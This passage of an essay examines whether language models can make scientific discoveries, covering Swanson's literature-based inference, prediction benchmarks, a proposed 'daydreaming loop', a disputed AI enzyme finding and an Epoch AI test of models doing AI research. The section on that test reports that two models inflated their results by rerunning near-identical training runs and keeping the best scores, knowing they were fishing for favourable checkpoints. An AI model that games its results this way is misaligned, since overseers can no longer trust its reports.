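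If so, the idea may not have been new in 1986. Swanson and Smalheiser avoided this problem by counting only what was in print, since nobody can find out what every researcher has privately considered. The trial tests Swanson's inference equally well either way, though it is perhaps slightly more convincing if the researchers had never heard of him, because they would have had no reason to want him to be right.

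The link seems to have become knowledge in 1989 rather than 1986, when Swanson had a new idea and some good reasons to believe it, but nobody had checked it. Medical researchers tested it by giving people fish oil, and they verified it only for primary Raynaud's, a narrower claim than Swanson had proposed. Even then, a careful reader would have wanted a larger trial. Swanson could learn the result by reading about it, as he had learned everything else, but he couldn't have got it from the articles available in 1986.

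### Predicting experiments from text

Swanson and Smalheiser described seven links in all, and later work supported several of them. But they chose which links to write about, so we can't tell from these cases how often such inferences fail. Measuring that requires collecting a large number of predictions and counting the misses as well as the hits. Researchers have done this with language models by asking them about experiments published after the models' training data ends.

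*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early test called BrainBench. Each of its 200 cases pairs the original summary of a recent neuroscience paper with an altered version that has the same background and methods but substantially different results. The person or model has to pick the original.

The researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to the words in each version and counted the version with the more probable wording as its choice, without asking the model any questions. The 15 models averaged 81.4% accuracy and 171 neuroscience experts averaged 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Models trained only to predict text did slightly better than the same models after further training for conversation, so passive learning from text was enough for this task.

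Luo and colleagues looked for signs that the models had memorised the papers and found none. The models also did much worse when they saw only the sentences about results, so they were using the rest of the summary. But researchers write the background after they know the results. Someone who has found that naps improve memory will probably introduce the study differently from someone who has found that they don't. The experts saw the same clues, so the comparison with people is fair, but models may score lower than 81.4% when predicting the results of studies that haven't begun.

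In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could predict which of two ideas for improving an AI system would work better. Models such as o3 did no better than guessing, even when they could look up earlier papers. The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and their results. Combined with a tool for finding papers, it chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. The model ran none of these experiments and learned only from other people's results, but it needed those results presented as comparisons like the ones it was tested on.

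The comparison with people used just 45 pairs. The system got 29 right, or 64.4%, and a majority vote of five experts got 22 right, or 48.9%. The seven-pair difference is suggestive but not strong evidence. The system did about as well when the older idea was the better one, and it scored 63.6% on a small set of unpublished ideas. These results suggest that it hadn't simply learned to spot the authors' own idea, which is usually the better one because authors tend to publish methods that beat the alternatives.

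Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got a similar result with a much smaller model. After training on past comparisons, the model was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. They did not compare the model with human experts, and their main test did not consist of later papers, so their result is weaker evidence about predicting the future.

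### Harder questions and overconfident answers

The results are much less impressive when models aren't given two answers to choose from. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments reported in papers published after March 2025. Some questions were multiple choice, and others required a number or an explanation in the model's own words. The models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%. Background information selected by experts raised the models' scores by about three percentage points on average, but background that the models wrote for themselves often made their answers worse.

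| Study | Task | Models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Pick the real summary of a neuroscience paper from two | 81.4% | 63.4% |
| Wen and colleagues | Pick the better of two AI research ideas (45 pairs) | 64.4%, after special training | 48.9% |
| Sehwag and colleagues | Predict a result in physics, chemistry or biology | 14–26% | about 20% |

In SciPredict, the experts were better than the models at judging which results they could predict. Sehwag and colleagues asked both to rate how predictable each result was without doing the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable, while the models' accuracy was about 20% whatever rating they gave.

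This matters more than the small difference in average scores. A laboratory that skipped the experiments its experts considered most predictable would be wrong about one result in five, compared with four in five if it relied on a model's ratings. In terms of the four-step argument, the experts had good reason to believe some of their predictions before anybody checked them. Some of the models' predictions were also correct, but the models' ratings didn't reliably identify which ones.

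In BrainBench, by contrast, the models were more often right when they were more confident. One likely reason for the difference is that Luo and colleagues measured confidence from the probabilities the models gave to the two summaries, whereas Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to rate their own confidence. A model's probabilities might contain information about its reliability that is missing from its self-ratings. The SciPredict questions were also harder, so the models may have had fewer answers to be confident about.

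Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well a model could predict the scores of 1,173 machine-learning experiments designed by people or AI systems. For each prediction, the model read a description of the experiment, along with earlier experiments in the same project and their scores. They divided each error by the typical change in score from one experiment to the next. If scores typically changed by two points, a prediction that was off by one point had an error of 0.5.

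Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.608. A perfect forecaster would still have an error of at least 0.211, because rerunning the same experiment can give a different score. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated this minimum by rerunning 24 of the experiments nine times each. The best models closed about half the gap between these two errors. This part of the study had no human forecasters, so we don't know whether people would have done better.

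Models' scores fell between 2024 and 2026 mostly, it seems, because the questions were harder, so the drop doesn't show that models became worse at prediction. Experts' scores also fell, from 63.4% on BrainBench to about 20% on SciPredict. Choosing the right result from two is easier than producing it, and predicting the next step in a project is easier than predicting the outcome of a new experiment from a written description. Training on past results of the same kind also made a large difference.

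The models in these studies are no longer the latest. Luo and colleagues used small models such as Llama 2. The newest models in SciPredict included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the newest in TasteVal's main test were Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Hong (2026) tested two later models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, but on ordinary office work at a research group, not on predicting experiments. The newest models could well do better than these figures suggest, but they would have to do much better before a laboratory could stop running experiments.

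### Patel's question and Branwen's daydreaming loop

Predicting an experiment's result is easier in one respect than what Swanson did, because somebody else has already asked the question. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* quotes Dwarkesh Patel asking a scientist he was interviewing why language models had memorised so much but hadn't made "a single new connection" that led to a discovery. He thought a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom, and that this pointed to a cure. Swanson had done more or less that, though he had memorised far less.

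The post's author had joked in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections and "we just haven’t asked them", but was less sure by early 2025. The joke still has a serious point, because a model that answers questions will not report a link between fish oil and Raynaud's unless somebody asks about one or the other, and a person who knows what to ask has already made much of the discovery.

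In *LLM Daydreaming*, Branwen argues that language models lack two things that human researchers have. They stop learning after training, so he compares them to people with amnesia who can't form new memories. He knows of nobody with that condition who has produced a major new idea. The models also don't think unless given a task, whereas people often have ideas about one problem while doing something else.

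Branwen proposes a "daydreaming loop" as one possible way to fill the gap. A program picks two items at random from a store of facts and asks a model to look for an interesting connection between them. A second model scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The program adds good ideas to the store, where it can combine them with others. Branwen expects almost all the combinations to be useless, and guesses that a system like this might cost up to 20 times as much to run as an ordinary one.

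The loop relies on good ideas often being easier to recognise than to have. But judging an idea interesting doesn't establish that it is true. Suppose one pair in 10,000 has a real and useful connection, and the second model accepts 90% of the real ones and 1% of the others. Out of 10,000 pairs, it would accept, on average, about 100 false ideas and 0.9 true ones. Fewer than one in a hundred ideas in the store would be true, and the program would start building new ideas on the false ones. Branwen raises this worry himself and asks whether something more reliable should review ideas before they enter the store. For a claim like Swanson's, that review would require testing on patients.

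AI systems settled several famous mathematical problems in 2026, so Branwen's claim that language models had yet to produce a genuine breakthrough is no longer true. But people had already posed those problems, and mathematicians could check the answers without an experiment.

Text-trained systems have also made progress on questions that need a laboratory. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that one of Anthropic's models designed proteins to attach to a particular target protein, and 40% of them did so. In an earlier competition, 3.7% of the human entrants' designs succeeded, but the conditions may have differed, so the comparison may be misleading. Still, laboratory tests confirmed that many of the model's new molecules worked, and nobody could have said which ones before the tests.

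### The repeats in viral DNA

A result that Anthropic announced in September 2026 may be the closest thing to an answer to Patel's question, although it is incomplete and someone else says he found it first. The result resembles CRISPR, which biologists first noticed in 1987 as odd repeats in the DNA of some bacteria. Experiments did not show until 2007 that the repeats help bacteria defend themselves against viruses. CRISPR later became the basis of a method for editing genes.

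Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) explains that its researchers wanted to see whether AI could find new enzyme systems systematically. They had Claude agents search DNA databases for unusual groups of genes involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026), the agents identified 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20 for further study. One candidate, found in viruses that infect bacteria, had repeats in its DNA like those in CRISPR. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that an agent spotted the repeats "by eye", so presumably it was reading the DNA sequence itself and not the output of a program designed to find them.

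*Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the search took about 950 agents 21 hours. A single agent would have needed more than two years of continuous work. This fits Branwen's expectation that finding something nobody has asked about will be expensive. But people had told the agents to search one kind of record for one kind of oddity, so the agents were not daydreaming.

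The agents chose where to look, but they didn't set any of the variables they studied. Other people had collected the viruses and sequenced their DNA. In this respect the agents were like the imaginary clerk who could have discovered Neptune from Challis's lists. Anyone with access to the same databases can check that the repeats exist, so observation is enough to verify that part of the finding.

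The system's function was still unknown in early October. Its similarity to CRISPR suggests that it may do something interesting, but not that it does the same thing. The obvious way to find out is to remove or change it and see what happens to the virus. Anthropic has a laboratory for such work, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes the company as saying that human scientists do all of the lab work. So although the agents proposed what to study, people will have to run the experiments to determine the system's function.

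Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, soon said that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he had described the pattern in unpublished doctoral work. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had also been sharing its research with Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists couldn't read them. Mestre didn't accuse the company of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The company had said that its scientists gave "only high-level direction".

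If Mestre is right about his own work, the finding was not new to the world, since his team already believed it. By Swanson and Smalheiser's standard it may have been new, because nothing had been published. Neither answer shows how much Claude contributed. If the agents found the repeats with little help and without having learned of Mestre's work, they did what a skilled biologist had done, and it matters little here that they came second. If the Copenhagen team's findings had reached them, or if people had steered them towards the right enzymes, they did much less. We can't tell which happened by checking the DNA, because the repeats would be there in any case.

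### Systems that could run experiments and still fell short

If text-trained systems mainly lacked the ability to act, we might expect them to make discoveries much more easily once they could run their own experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this by the research group Epoch AI. The researchers gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each on specialised AI chips to invent a better way to train a language model that has already learned to predict text. The models could write code, run as many experiments as the time allowed, and learn from the results, but they had no internet access.

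Epoch AI compared the results of GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 with a method recently published by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 had seen the paper. GPT-5.6 Sol's best method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, adjusted for how much it slowed training, and the model seems to have copied that method from earlier work. Fable 5's method achieved no real improvement.

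Both models also overstated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If a method does nothing and scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will still be about 1.5 points above the average, so the method will appear to work. The models' notes showed that they understood this. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well.

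These models had acted, made predictions and compared them with outcomes, which is all that steps 2 to 4 require. But they kept only the favourable outcomes, so their tests could hardly show that the methods they had proposed didn't work. People at Epoch AI had to verify the results by going through the records to find out what the experiments had shown.

Epoch AI's comparison doesn't show that AI systems can't do this kind of research, because it set two AI attempts against one human success, and most human attempts to invent a training method probably fail too. A lack of ideas wasn't the only problem, since newer models that already knew about the human method still failed to match it, as did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also draws a pessimistic conclusion from two case studies, and notes that AI systems do better on narrow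 tasks where success is easy to verify.

TasteVal is a good example of such tasks. In its main test, models designed a series of machine-learning experiments to get the best score on a problem, and each experiment gave a clear result fairly quickly. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much compute as the best human expert to reach a comparable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the scores on four of the tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, but we would expect it if these systems depend heavily on a reliable check.

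Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. Most submissions adjusted or combined known methods, and none had an entirely new part. The same was true of the human experts' submissions, so this is little evidence of a difference between people and AI. Inventing a method may just be a poor use of 40 hours of computing when known methods can still be improved.

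TasteVal also directly tests whether the learner has to act. The model that designed the experiments was not allowed to run any code. It described each experiment, and a second model ran it and reported the results. To see whether this was a handicap, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do the same tasks alone, both designing and running the experiments. Its efficiency relative to the best human expert was 0.80 when it worked alone and 0.84 when it only designed the experiments and read the reports. The uncertainty is large enough that either arrangement could be better, but there was no sign that the model learned less when another model ran the experiments.
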